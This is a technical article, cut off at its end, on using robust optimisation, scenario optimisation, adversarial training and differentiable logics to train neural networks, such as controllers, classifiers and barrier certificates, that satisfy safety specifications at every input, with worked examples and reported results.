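# Robust optimisation and scenario optimisation for enforcing neural network specifications

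## What does it mean for a network to satisfy a specification at every input?

Robust optimisation and scenario optimisation both solve optimisation problems whose constraints depend on an uncertain quantity, such as a disturbance, a measurement error or an unseen input. Robust optimisation requires the constraint to hold for every value the uncertain quantity can take. Scenario optimisation draws finitely many values at random, requires the constraint to hold for those, and bounds the probability that a new random value violates it. Both methods come from operations research and control engineering. Researchers now also use them to train neural networks that must satisfy a safety rule, because such a rule typically covers a continuum of inputs while a training run can evaluate only finitely many.

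### Specifications as inequalities

A neural network is a function f_θ that sends an input vector x through alternating linear and nonlinear layers and returns an output. The vector θ holds all the adjustable numbers (the weights and biases), and training means choosing θ. A specification is a condition of the form

h(θ, x) ≤ 0 for every x in X,

where X is a fixed set of inputs and h is a real-valued function that the designer has to write down. A positive value of h marks a violation, and its size measures how bad the violation is.

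Specifications are often first written as logical formulas. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write them as "for all x, a precondition on x implies a postcondition on the network's output". The precondition becomes the set X and the postcondition becomes the constraint function h. If there are several postconditions, h can be the maximum of their constraint functions, which is at or below zero exactly when all of them are, as Calafiore and Campi (2005) point out in *Uncertain convex programs*.

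In the most familiar example, image classification, X contains every image within radius ρ of an image with a known label, under a distance the designer picks. The network should give every image in X that same label, so h is the highest score it gives to any wrong label minus the score of the right one.

For a controller, the specification is often just a bound on the output. Flinkow and colleagues train a small network to steer a gliding drone by shifting its centre of mass. When the drone is close to its intended path and at a suitable pitch angle, the output must stay between 0.184 and 0.19. Here h is the larger of 0.184 − f_θ(x) and f_θ(x) − 0.19.

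Certificate functions are less direct. A certificate is a function on the states of a system whose inequalities, if they hold throughout a region, prove something about the system's behaviour, so nobody has to simulate every trajectory. The 2022 survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) lists Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and contraction metrics as the common types. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train a network B_θ to be a barrier. It must be positive on all unsafe states, zero or negative on all starting states, and strictly falling along the system's motion wherever it equals zero. A trajectory that starts at or below zero would have to cross zero on the way up to reach an unsafe state, and at zero B_θ is falling, so the trajectory can't get there. (To turn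 a strict inequality into h ≤ 0, one adds a small margin.)

In the last of those conditions, the set where B_θ equals zero moves whenever θ changes, so X isn't fixed. Other certificates avoid this, including the one in *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026), where all the regions are fixed in advance. That certificate is used to show that a system subject to random noise reaches a goal before it enters an unsafe set. It must be nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 on the starting states, at least some level L on the unsafe states, and decreasing in expectation outside the goal and unsafe sets. If these inequalities hold, the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/L, so L = 20 guarantees at least 95%.

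A much smaller example will do for most of what follows. A controller reads the distance to an obstacle, between 0 and 10 m, and the vehicle's speed, between 5 and 30 m/s. It outputs an acceleration, and throughout that rectangle it must brake with at least 1 m/s². So x = (d, v), X = [0, 10] × [5, 30], and

h(θ, x) = f_θ(d, v) + 1 ≤ 0 for every (d, v) in X.

### Why zero training loss is not enough

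One simple way to train the braking controller is to lay a fine grid over the rectangle and penalise max(0, h) at every grid point. A spacing of 0.1 in each direction gives 101 × 251 = 25,351 points. If the penalty reaches exactly zero, the controller satisfies the specification at every grid point, but it may still violate it between them.

It may not. Consider

f(d, v) = −2 + 4 · max(0, 1 − |d − 5.05|/0.04 − |v − 20.05|/0.04).

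This is a neural network with five hidden units, all using the activation ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Four units compute the two absolute values and the fifth applies the outer maximum. At every grid point the network commands −2, which is well within the specification. At 5.05 m and 20.05 m/s, in the middle of a grid cell, it commands +2 and the vehicle accelerates towards the obstacle. The loss does not limit how steeply the output can change between neighbouring grid points. A finer grid would detect this spike but would still miss a sufficiently narrow one.

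Measurements by Flinkow and colleagues suggest that the problem is real, even though ordinary training is unlikely to produce a spike this contrived. For each test input, they checked the constraint at one random point in the relevant region, then used a gradient-based search to look for a violation in the same region. On handwritten digits, where the constraint limited how much the outputs could change under a small perturbation of the pixels, a normally trained network with 99.30% accuracy passed 85.64% of the random checks and 0.49% of the searched ones. Adding a training penalty at points found by search helps a great deal, but a difference between the two pass rates can remain. One of their drone controllers, trained that way to keep its output from changing too quickly, passed 100% of the random checks and 71.88% of the searched ones. Even the lower figure may be too high, since a search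 can miss violations that exist.

| Constraint | Training | Passed at random points | Passed at searched points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: small change in outputs | ordinary | 85.64% | 0.49% |
| Digits: small change in outputs | with constraint penalty | 98.08% | 92.38% |
| Drone: output between 0.184 and 0.19 | ordinary | 23.44% | 0.00% |
| Drone: output between 0.184 and 0.19 | with constraint penalty | 100.00% | 95.31% |
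| Drone: output changes slowly | with constraint penalty | 100.00% | 71.88% |

*Results from Flinkow and colleagues; the penalised rows all use the same penalty, a differentiable logic called DL2.*

Trained certificates have the same problem. When Kong and colleagues checked pre-trained certificate networks on random states without further adjustment, at least one state broke a condition in every case study. The method in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) assumes such failures can occur, so even a candidate that meets the conditions at every sample goes to a verifier, a program that checks the whole domain and returns counterexamples for the next round of training. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) address the same concern by monitoring the certificate during deployment, where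 evidence against it can accumulate.

### Three programs

Let J(θ) be the quantity the designer wants to keep small, such as the ordinary training loss. The programs below all minimise J(θ) and differ only in the constraint. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) presents them together in much the same way for convex problems.

| Program | Constraint on θ | What it needs | What a solution guarantees |
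|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | h(θ, x) ≤ 0 for every x in X | the set X, and a way to find or bound the largest h over it | no violation anywhere in X |
| Chance-constrained | P(h(θ, x) > 0) ≤ ε | a distribution P on X, and a level ε | a violation with probability at most ε when x comes from P |
| Scenario | h(θ, xᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N | N independent samples from P | no violation at those N samples; anything more takes a theorem |

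The robust program is also called semi-infinite because it has finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. It does not use probability, so an input that occurs once in a billion years counts as much as one that occurs every second.

The chance-constrained program requires V(θ) ≤ ε, where the violation probability V(θ) = P(h(θ, x) > 0) is the probability that a newly drawn x breaks the constraint. For the controller with the spike, the violating region is a diamond of area 0.0018 in a rectangle of area 250. If P is uniform, V(θ) is about 7 in a million, so this controller satisfies the chance constraint at ε = 0.00001 but fails the robust program.

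The scenario program replaces the infinite family with N random members of it, called scenarios. A scenario can be more than a single input. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), it is a whole sequence of disturbances over the period the controller plans for. Since the samples are random, the solution θ_N and its violation V(θ_N) are random too. The samples can miss a bad region entirely, as 10,000 uniform samples would miss the diamond about 93% of the time. Scenario guarantees therefore have two parameters. The violation level ε is the claimed upper bound on V(θ_N), and the confidence parameter β is the probability, over the draw of the samples, that the claim is wrong. A typical statement is "with confidence at least 1 − β, V(θ_N) ≤ ε". The scenario theorem gives the N needed for such a guarantee.

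As Calafiore and Campi stress, P is both the distribution from which the samples are drawn and the measure by which the result is judged. Sometimes P describes how often inputs actually occur, and sometimes it only expresses how much the designer cares about them. Suppose the braking controller fails whenever the distance is under 1 m and the speed is over 25 m/s. Its failure probability is 2% under the uniform distribution on the rectangle, but might be close to zero under a distribution fitted to ordinary driving. The designer doesn't need a formula for P, because Calafiore and Campi's bound holds whatever P is, even when the samples are just recorded observations from an unknown source.

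Any θ that satisfies the robust program also satisfies every scenario program built from it, because the scenario program only drops constraints. The scenario optimum is therefore never worse than the robust one in terms of J, and if the scenario program has no solution, neither does the robust program. In the other direction, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues knew of no clear connection between solving the scenario program and being feasible for the robust one.

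The optima can also differ greatly. In an extreme example from Calafiore and Campi, x is uniform on [0, 1] and the goal is to minimise a number θ. The constraint requires θ ≥ 1,000,000 when x is at most 0.000001, and θ ≥ 0 otherwise. The robust optimum is a million, but the chance-constrained optimum is zero for any ε above one in a million. Calafiore and Campi present this as the improvement in performance that a tiny relaxation can bring, which is reasonable if θ is a cost. For a safety specification it looks more like a warning, since the optimiser gets the whole improvement by violating the constraint on rare inputs.

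### Where the programs come from

Worst-case reasoning in statistical decision theory goes back to Abraham Wald. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance constraints for linear programs in 1959. Robust optimisation became a field of its own in the late 1990s. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, credit this growth to the work of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski and of El Ghaoui and colleagues, together with faster computers and new algorithms for convex problems.

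Robust optimisation was attractive partly because it was fast. In a portfolio example from the same survey, eight instances of a probabilistic formulation took about 5.2 hours to solve exactly, while 600 robust instances took under ten minutes. But that speed depends on the uncertainty having a convenient shape. For general constraints, the robust program can be intractable even when each constraint is convex and easy to handle on its own (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009).

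The scenario approach was a response to this. Calafiore and Campi's 2005 paper proposed sampling the constraints and gave an explicit bound on how many samples are enough. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) applied the idea to a wide class of control problems for which no efficient exact method is known. Calafiore and Campi accepted robustness against most situations, rather than all, so that a standard solver could handle the problem.

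### Two sources of difficulty

All of this theory relies on convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. If a search on such a function can't go any further downhill, it has found the global minimum. A concave function is a convex function turned upside down, and is easy to maximise. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

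If the braking network is replaced with a linear controller, f = w₁d + w₂v + b, then for fixed parameters its highest output over the rectangle always occurs at one of the four corners. The infinitely many constraints therefore reduce to four inequalities, each linear in w₁, w₂ and b. If J is also linear, the robust program is a linear program.

Hidden layers break this in two separate ways. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) described both in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, where they formulated adversarial training (training on deliberately bad perturbations of the data) as robust optimisation.

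If h is non-concave in x, the inner maximisation, which finds the worst input for a fixed θ, is hard. For example, the output of the controller with the spike is flat outside the diamond, so a gradient search that starts there has no slope to follow and never moves.

h may be non-convex in θ, in which case training is hard even if the worst inputs are already known. For example, a braking controller might have two hidden units that both read only the speed v. One unit computes ReLU(v) and has output weight −1. The other computes ReLU(−v), which is always zero here, and has output weight 0. The controller commands −v, which satisfies the specification throughout X. Swapping the two units changes the parameter vector but not the function. Averaging the original and swapped vectors makes both input weights zero, so the resulting controller outputs zero for every input and violates the specification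 throughout X.

The non-concavity of h in x and its non-convexity in θ both make the robust program harder to solve. Non-concavity in x doesn't affect the scenario program, which evaluates h only at the N samples and doesn't search over x. Non-convexity in θ still matters, because Calafiore and Campi's bound assumes that h is convex in the decision variables, and it generally isn't for a network with trainable hidden layers.

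## How does robust optimisation handle infinitely many constraints, and how is it used to train networks?

Some infinite families of inequalities are equivalent to a short finite list, and classical robust optimisation consists largely of finding such lists. This is rarely possible for networks with hidden layers, so most training methods instead search for inputs that violate the constraints, though they can miss some.

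### Exact reformulation

For a linear braking controller it is enough to check the corners of the input rectangle. But a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, so this soon becomes impossible. A formula does the same job. Let the box have centre c and half-widths r, and write each input as x = c + z, where zᵢ lies between −rᵢ and rᵢ. The controller's output is then w·c + b + Σ wᵢzᵢ. Each term of the sum depends only on its own zᵢ, so one can maximise the terms separately. The largest value of wᵢzᵢ is rᵢ|wᵢ|, at whichever end of the interval matches the sign of wᵢ. So the infinite family

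w·x + b ≤ −1 for every x in the box

holds exactly when the single inequality

w·c + b + Σ rᵢ|wᵢ| ≤ −1

holds. In the braking example c = (5, 17.5) and r = (5, 12.5). Take w = (0.2, −0.3) and b = −2. The output at the centre is 1 − 5.25 − 2 = −6.25, and the deviations can add at most 5 × 0.2 + 12.5 × 0.3 = 4.75. The worst output is therefore −1.5, at distance 10 and speed 5. That is below −1, so this controller satisfies the specification at every point of the rectangle.

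During training w is unknown, and the absolute values make the inequality nonlinear. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard remedy of replacing each rᵢ|wᵢ| with a new variable tᵢ and requiring tᵢ ≥ rᵢwᵢ and tᵢ ≥ −rᵢwᵢ. This takes 2n + 1 linear inequalities. An image of 28 × 28 pixels needs 1,569 of them, while the number of corners has 237 digits.

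Other shapes need a more general argument, which Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) give for any X with flat sides in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*. They write the constraint as "the maximum over X is at most the limit". Finding this maximum is a linear program, so it has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Every feasible point of the dual gives an upper bound on the maximum, so the constraint holds if any one of these bounds is at most the limit. The optimiser can search for such a point and the controller's parameters at the same time.

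For the box, a dual point is a pair of nonnegative vectors p and q with p − q = w, and its bound on the deviations is Σ rᵢ(pᵢ + qᵢ). Choosing p = (0.2, 0) and q = (0, 0.3) gives the exact value, 4.75. Choosing p = (0.3, 0) and q = (0.1, 0.3) gives 5.75, which is still a correct upper bound, but it puts the worst output at −0.5, so it doesn't prove the specification. A poor dual point can therefore make a safe controller look unsafe, but it can't make an unsafe controller look safe.

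The shape of X determines the type of optimisation problem. If X is the ellipse that fits inside the rectangle, the sum 1 + 3.75 becomes √(1² + 3.75²) ≈ 3.88, the worst output is about −2.37, and the program is conic quadratic instead of linear. Bertsimas and colleagues report that robust linear programs are tractable for most uncertainty sets of practical interest. According to *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021), exact reformulations also exist when the constraint is concave in the uncertain quantity, because duality still gives the exact maximum.

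### What a hidden layer changes

A network with hidden layers is generally neither linear nor concave in its input. For example, the controller that has the spike commands −2 m/s² at all four corners of the rectangle and +2 m/s² in the middle of a grid cell, so checking only the corners would give an error of 4 m/s². One workaround is to replace the network with a linear approximation near each training input and apply the exact formula to the approximation. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* includes such a method, which improves accuracy on perturbed images. But a linear approximation is not an upper bound. The controller's output is flat outside the spike, so an approximation taken at any point there predicts −2 m/s² everywhere.

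A ReLU network is piecewise linear because each hidden unit is either on or off, and the inputs that share an on/off pattern form a region with flat sides on which the output is linear. Solving one linear program per region and taking the largest result gives the exact maximum. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, the units' switching lines cut the plane into at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions, which a computer handles easily. With 784 pixels as input, the same 100 units can create 2¹⁰⁰ regions, about 10³⁰.

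In general, a cleverer algorithm probably cannot avoid the enumeration. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that it is coNP-hard to decide whether a network stays below a limit throughout X, even when the network has a single hidden layer and one output. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) had already shown that, for networks that small, it is NP-hard to decide whether some permitted input produces an output in a given set. The 2024 proof works for any X that contains an open set, so the hardness does not depend on an unusual input region.

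The construction is short. Take a graph whose edges carry positive or negative weights, and ask whether its nodes can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have positive total weight. This problem is NP-complete. Now build the network

f(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ (ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)) = Σ wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|,

with one input per node and one term per edge. If x marks one group with ones and the other with zeros, f(x) is exactly the weight between the groups. For any other x, one can slide a threshold through the values of x and split the nodes into those above and those below. Adding up the weights of these splits over all thresholds gives f(x), so if f(x) is positive, some split has positive weight. A program that could always decide quickly whether f ≤ 0 everywhere would therefore solve the graph problem quickly. And since scaling x by a positive factor scales f(x) by the same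 factor, a positive value anywhere implies one in any small ball around the origin.

Even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They also show that enumerating the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long logical satisfiability problems take to solve. The difficulty comes from hidden layers with nonlinear units. If every unit just passes on its weighted sum, the problem reduces to a linear program, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026).

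All of these are worst-case results. They mean that no fast method can find the exact maximum of every network, but the maximum of a particular trained network need not be hard to find, and for small networks it often isn't.

### Building the list of constraints as needed

When no finite list is available in advance, one can build it up gradually. This idea goes by many names, among them the cutting-set, exchange, outer-approximation and adversarial method. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) remarks that people sometimes use it without knowing that it already exists. The version due to Mutapcic and Boyd, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes, runs as follows:

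1. Choose a finite set S of inputs.
2. Minimise J(θ) subject to h(θ, x) ≤ 0 for the inputs in S only.
3. For the resulting θ, find the input in X at which h(θ, x) is largest.
4. If that value is at most a small tolerance τ, stop. Otherwise add the input to S and go back to step 2.

Suppose a designer wants to change the linear controller 0.05d − 0.3v + 1 as little as possible so that it meets the braking specification. J is the sum of the squared changes to the three parameters, and S starts empty.

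| Round | Inputs in S | Controller | J | Worst input (d, v) | Output there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.05d − 0.3v + 1 | 0 | (10, 5) | 0 |
| 2 | (10, 5) | −0.029d − 0.340v + 0.992 | 0.0079 | (0, 5) | −0.706 |
| 3 | (10, 5), (0, 5) | −0.396v + 0.981 | 0.0121 | any d, with v = 5 | −1 |

In round 2, correcting the output at the corner (10, 5) flips the sign of the distance weight, so the worst corner moves to (0, 5). In round 3, the worst output is exactly −1, so the method stops, having satisfied all of the infinitely many constraints by enforcing only two.

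If both optimisation steps are exact, then when the algorithm stops, the controller satisfies the specification throughout X, up to the tolerance, because step 3 has found the true maximum. Step 2 imposes only some of the constraints, so the value of J in every round is a lower bound on the robust optimum. The final controller is therefore at least as good as the best robust solution, and with zero tolerance it is the best robust solution. *Distributionally Robust Control with Constraints on Linear Unidimensional Projections* (2025) gives conditions under which standard solvers can do both steps: h should be convex in the decision variables and concave in x, and both sets should be convex.

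It is less clear how many rounds this takes. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) cites an upper bound of (1 + O(1/τ))ⁿ for n decision variables and tolerance τ. With three parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is already around a million rounds, and for a network it is too large to be useful. Gorissen and colleagues report that the method often needs only a few rounds in practice.

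Each new input here depends on the current solution, unlike the inputs in a scenario program. This makes the new inputs much more informative, but a bound for independently drawn scenarios doesn't apply to them.

For a network, neither step is exact, but only errors in step 3 can leave the specification violated. If step 2 returns only a local minimum but step 3 still finds the true maximum, the final network satisfies the specification, though its J may be worse than necessary and the values of J no longer bound the optimum. If step 3 is a heuristic search, any violation it finds is real and can be added to S. But when the search finds none, the method stops without having shown that the specification holds at the inputs it didn't visit.

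### Adversarial training

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues made a heuristic version of this method the standard way to train robust image classifiers. It starts from a training image x, possibly with some random noise added, and repeats the step

x′ ← Π[x′ + η · sign(∇h(θ, x′))].

The gradient ∇h gives the direction in which the violation grows fastest, η is the step size, and Π moves the image back into the permitted region, usually the set of images whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most ρ. After a fixed number of steps of this projected gradient search, training adjusts θ to reduce the loss at the image found, then moves on to the next batch.

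Unlike the cutting-set method, adversarial training doesn't keep a list of the bad inputs it finds. It makes one small change to θ, discards those inputs and searches again. It also minimises an average loss rather than imposing a constraint. The average is taken over the training images, using the worst loss found near each one, so a large violation near one image can be offset by low losses near others.

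The search returns some input x̂ in X, and therefore

h(θ, x̂) ≤ max h(θ, x) over all x in X.

Training lowers the left-hand side, but the specification limits the right-hand side. A lower bound on a maximum can be arbitrarily small even when the maximum is large. Repeating the search from random starting points narrows the gap for many networks, but it would hardly help with the braking controller, because a start has to land inside the spike. The spike covers 0.0032 of an area of 250, so the chance that at least one of a thousand uniform random starts lands in it is about 1.3%. The search also covers only the neighbourhoods of training images, so even an exact maximum over those would not establish how the network behaves near other images.

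This gap has often appeared in image classification. Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and used it to re-test more than 50 supposedly robust models. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the original evaluations had overestimated robustness by more than ten percentage points in most cases. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that adversarially trained models classify 82–94% of unmodified images correctly, but only 27–64% when an attack can change pixels by up to 8/255. The accuracies under attack were measured with AutoAttack, so they are upper limits too. *VanillaBench* also finds that these models are substantially less accurate on unmodified images than models of the same architecture without adversarial training.

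### From logical formulas to losses

Adversarial training in this form handles one type of specification. Property-driven training extends it to rules that engineers write as logical formulas. In their 2025 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary prediction loss and the largest constraint loss that a gradient search could find in the region where the precondition holds.

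ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, provides an example of the translation. Its networks score five possible advisories, and a high score marks a bad action. One property requires that "clear of conflict" not get the highest score when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 ft/s, and the own aircraft flies at 1,145 ft/s or more. The three conditions on distance and speed define X, a box of inputs. The rest of the property is a disjunction, because at least one of the other four advisories must score higher than "clear of conflict".

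A differentiable logic turns such a formula into a number that gradient descent can reduce. In DL2, one of the best known, "a ≤ b" becomes max(0, a − b), "and" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 5 and the others score 3, 4, 4.5 and 2. Leaving aside a small term for ties, the loss is the product of the gaps between 5 and the other scores, 2 × 1 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. If any of the other scores reaches 5, its factor becomes zero and so does the product, as an "or" requires.

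Gödel logic uses truth values between 0 and 1 and takes the minimum for "and", so only the condition that is currently worst gets any gradient. Ideally, improving any part of a conjunction would improve the whole (shadow-lifting), stating a condition twice would change nothing, and how conditions are grouped wouldn't matter. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no operation has all three properties. DL2's addition, for example, doubles the penalty for a condition stated twice. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) formalised several of these logics in the proof assistant Rocq, and in doing so found and corrected errors in the published literature.

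No single logic performed best in all of the 2025 experiments. On the drone controller's slow-change rule, the controller trained with one fuzzy logic passed 93.75% of the searched checks, compared with 71.88% for DL2. On the rule that bounds the output, DL2 did better, with 95.31% against 82.81–85.94% for the fuzzy logics. The constraints also reduced accuracy. With DL2 on the slow-change rule, the typical prediction error rose from 0.00036 to 0.0018, which is about 15% of the controller's whole output range.

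All of those pass rates come from searches. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) also used a verifier, Marabou, on a random subset of the test images, with 30 seconds per case. It compared existing logics with its own, Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL).

| Constraint | Logic | No violation found by search | Proved | Undecided after 30 s |
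|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing not confused with footwear | DL2 | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| Clothing not confused with footwear | QLL | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| Digits keep their label | Gödel | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Digits keep their label | DL2 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Digits keep their label | QLL | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |
| Dice: exactly one of two opposite faces | DL2 | 90.0% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
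| Dice: exactly one of two opposite faces | QLL | 51.5% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

*Means over five training runs, from Flinkow and colleagues (2026). Each constraint must hold for every image within a fixed distance of the test image.*

The Gödel result is the most striking. A gradient search found no violation for 94.7% of the digits, but the verifier proved the constraint for none of the digits it checked. Timeouts can't explain this gap, because the verifier left only 0.4% undecided and found real violations for the others.

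The losses themselves are probably part of the explanation. DL2's loss is zero wherever the constraint holds, so a search that starts at a satisfied point has no gradient to follow, and the fuzzy logics have similar flat regions. Both training and the measured pass rates then rely on a weak search. QLL assigns negative values to satisfied constraints and keeps a gradient there. For "and" it uses the smooth function (1/p) · log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ), which is always slightly above the larger of a and b and approaches it as p grows.

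QLL narrows the gap between search and proof but does not close it, and the results vary a lot between runs (the 46.0% has a standard deviation of 23.2 points). The networks and datasets are small, and the 2026 paper describes its experiments as purely demonstrative. It also gives no bound connecting a low loss to the truth of the formula. QLL's smooth "or" can even be negative when both alternatives fail by a small amount.

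### Semi-infinite constrained learning

Does training need the worst input at all? Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, argue that it doesn't. They start from a trade-off that adversarial training leaves to trial and error, between accuracy on perturbed images and accuracy on clean ones, and write it as a constrained problem:

minimise the average over the data of max ℓ(f_θ(x + u), y) over all permitted perturbations u,

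subject to the average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) being at most κ.

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, y the correct label and κ the highest clean loss the designer will accept. The maximum inside the objective usually makes the problem hard to solve. The reformulation removes it by introducing a new variable t(x, y) for each data point, minimising the average of t, and requiring ℓ(f_θ(x + u), y) ≤ t(x, y) for almost every u. The resulting semi-infinite program has infinitely many constraints, but t enters it linearly, so duality can be used even though the network is not convex.

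The dual assigns a weight to each constraint, and for a given data point these weights form a probability distribution λ over perturbations. The maximum over u becomes a maximum over distributions:

max ℓ(f_θ(x + u), y) over u = sup E[ℓ(f_θ(x + u), y)] over λ, with u drawn from λ.

The reason is simple. An average can't exceed the maximum, and a distribution concentrated near the worst perturbation comes as close to it as one likes. What Robey and colleagues add is a formula for the best distribution of a given smoothness:

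λ(u) = max(0, ℓ(f_θ(x + u), y) − μ) / γ.

Perturbations whose loss is below the threshold μ get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to how far their loss exceeds it. The constant γ controls the smoothness, and μ follows from it because the weights must integrate to one.

For example, suppose u lies between 0 and 1 and the loss at u is u, so the maximum loss is 1. With μ = 0, the density is 2u and the average loss is 2/3. With μ = 0.9, all the weight lies between 0.9 and 1 and the average loss is about 0.967. The average approaches 1 as γ goes to zero but doesn't reach it for any smooth density. The equivalence with worst-case training therefore holds only in the limit, and a practical algorithm only approximates it.

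With max(0, h) as the loss, the controller with the spike has an average loss of about 0.000007 over uniformly drawn inputs, so the spike would have little effect on ordinary training. Under the distribution with μ = 0, which is proportional to the loss, the average is 1.5, because all the probability falls on the violating region. Training on samples from that distribution would remove the spike. But the reformulation only turns the maximisation into a sampling problem, and drawing those samples requires knowing where the loss is positive, which is the original search problem.

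The resulting algorithm, DALE, samples approximately. It sets μ = 0 and uses Langevin sampling, which is gradient search with random noise added at every step. Each round of training has three parts:

1. For every image in the batch, take several noisy gradient steps towards higher loss and move the result back into the permitted region after each step.
2. Change θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed images plus ν times the loss on the clean ones.
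3. Raise ν if the clean loss is above κ and lower it otherwise, but never below zero.

The multiplier ν sets how heavily training penalises clean errors. It rises early in training, when the network still exceeds the limit on these errors, and falls later, which gives robustness more relative weight.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
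| Ordinary | 99.3% | 1.46% | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| Projected gradient search | 98.1% | 93.1% | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 98.9% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 98.9% | 93.5% | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| DALE, κ = 0.5 | 99.3% | 94.0% | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, κ = 0.8 | 99.0% | 94.3% | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, κ = 1.0 | 99.1% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 51.7% |

*Results of 2021, from Robey and colleagues. TRADES and MART are earlier variants of adversarial training. The permitted pixel change is 0.3 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8/255 on CIFAR-10; the attacks are gradient searches of 10 and 20 steps.*

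These were good results at the time. On CIFAR-10, DALE with κ = 0.8 was the only method in the comparison with at least 85% clean and 50% attacked accuracy. It is debatable how much of this comes from the constrained formulation, because Robey and colleagues got nearly the same accuracies (86.4% clean and 49.5% attacked) when they fixed ν at 0.1 instead of adapting it. The short gradient attacks are weaker than AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower.

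### What the learning guarantees cover

Robey and colleagues also prove that their method generalises. With high probability over the training data, the optimal value of the empirical dual problem is close to that of the constrained problem on the full data distribution, and some minimiser of the empirical problem keeps the average clean loss below κ plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. They assume that the class of networks is rich enough to approximate the average of any two of its members' outputs, and that average worst-case losses on the training set are close to those on new data for all networks in the class at once. There is evidence that the second assumption holds for deep networks.

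Even if every assumption holds, the result concerns the average worst-case loss, which can be small for a network whose worst-case loss is zero near 99% of images and large near the remaining 1%. The proof guarantees that a suitable minimiser exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. The theorem also uses the exact worst-case loss, which the algorithm never computes.

In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) get closer to a specification by requiring each constraint to hold at almost every point of the data distribution. They do this because a constraint on the average limits neither how often violations occur nor how large they are. But with finitely many samples, they again seek a probabilistic guarantee: the loss is near its optimal value, and the constraint holds with probability at least 1 − ε for a new data point.

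One of their examples shows that reaching the optimal value can take very many samples. The problem is to minimise (θ − 1)², subject to θ ≤ x for every x that can occur between 0 and 1. The robust solution is θ = 0. With a finite sample, the solution is the smallest x observed. If x is uniform, that is typically around 0.001 after a thousand samples. But if small values are very rare, for instance because the probability of an x below t is e^(1 − 1/t), the smallest x observed is typically around 0.13 after a thousand samples and still around 0.07 after a million. These solutions have a tiny probability of violating the constraint, but they are still well away from the robust one.

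Boero and colleagues explain this with the dual multipliers. The multiplier at a data point measures how strongly the optimum depends on the constraint there, relative to how likely the point is to appear in a sample. Large multipliers therefore mark constraints that strongly affect the optimum but rarely appear in a sample, and in the example the multiplier at x = 0 is infinite. Boero and colleagues cap the multipliers, which is equivalent to letting the solution violate a few constraints for a penalty. Capping improves generalisation and is sensible for noisy data, but for a safety specification it gives up the rare, demanding constraints that the designer may have written the specification to enforce.

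A specification needs a different kind of guarantee: an upper bound on h(θ, x) over all of X for the θ that training returns. This bound requires no distribution over inputs and no assumption about how well training went. For the linear controller, any dual point gives such a bound, even a poor one. For networks with hidden layers, training methods that compute sound bounds or use a verifier aim to provide one too.

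## How can training guarantee that a constraint holds at every point?

To get a guarantee for every input, one replaces the search for bad inputs with a sound bound, a computed number U(θ) with

max h(θ, x) over all x in X ≤ U(θ),

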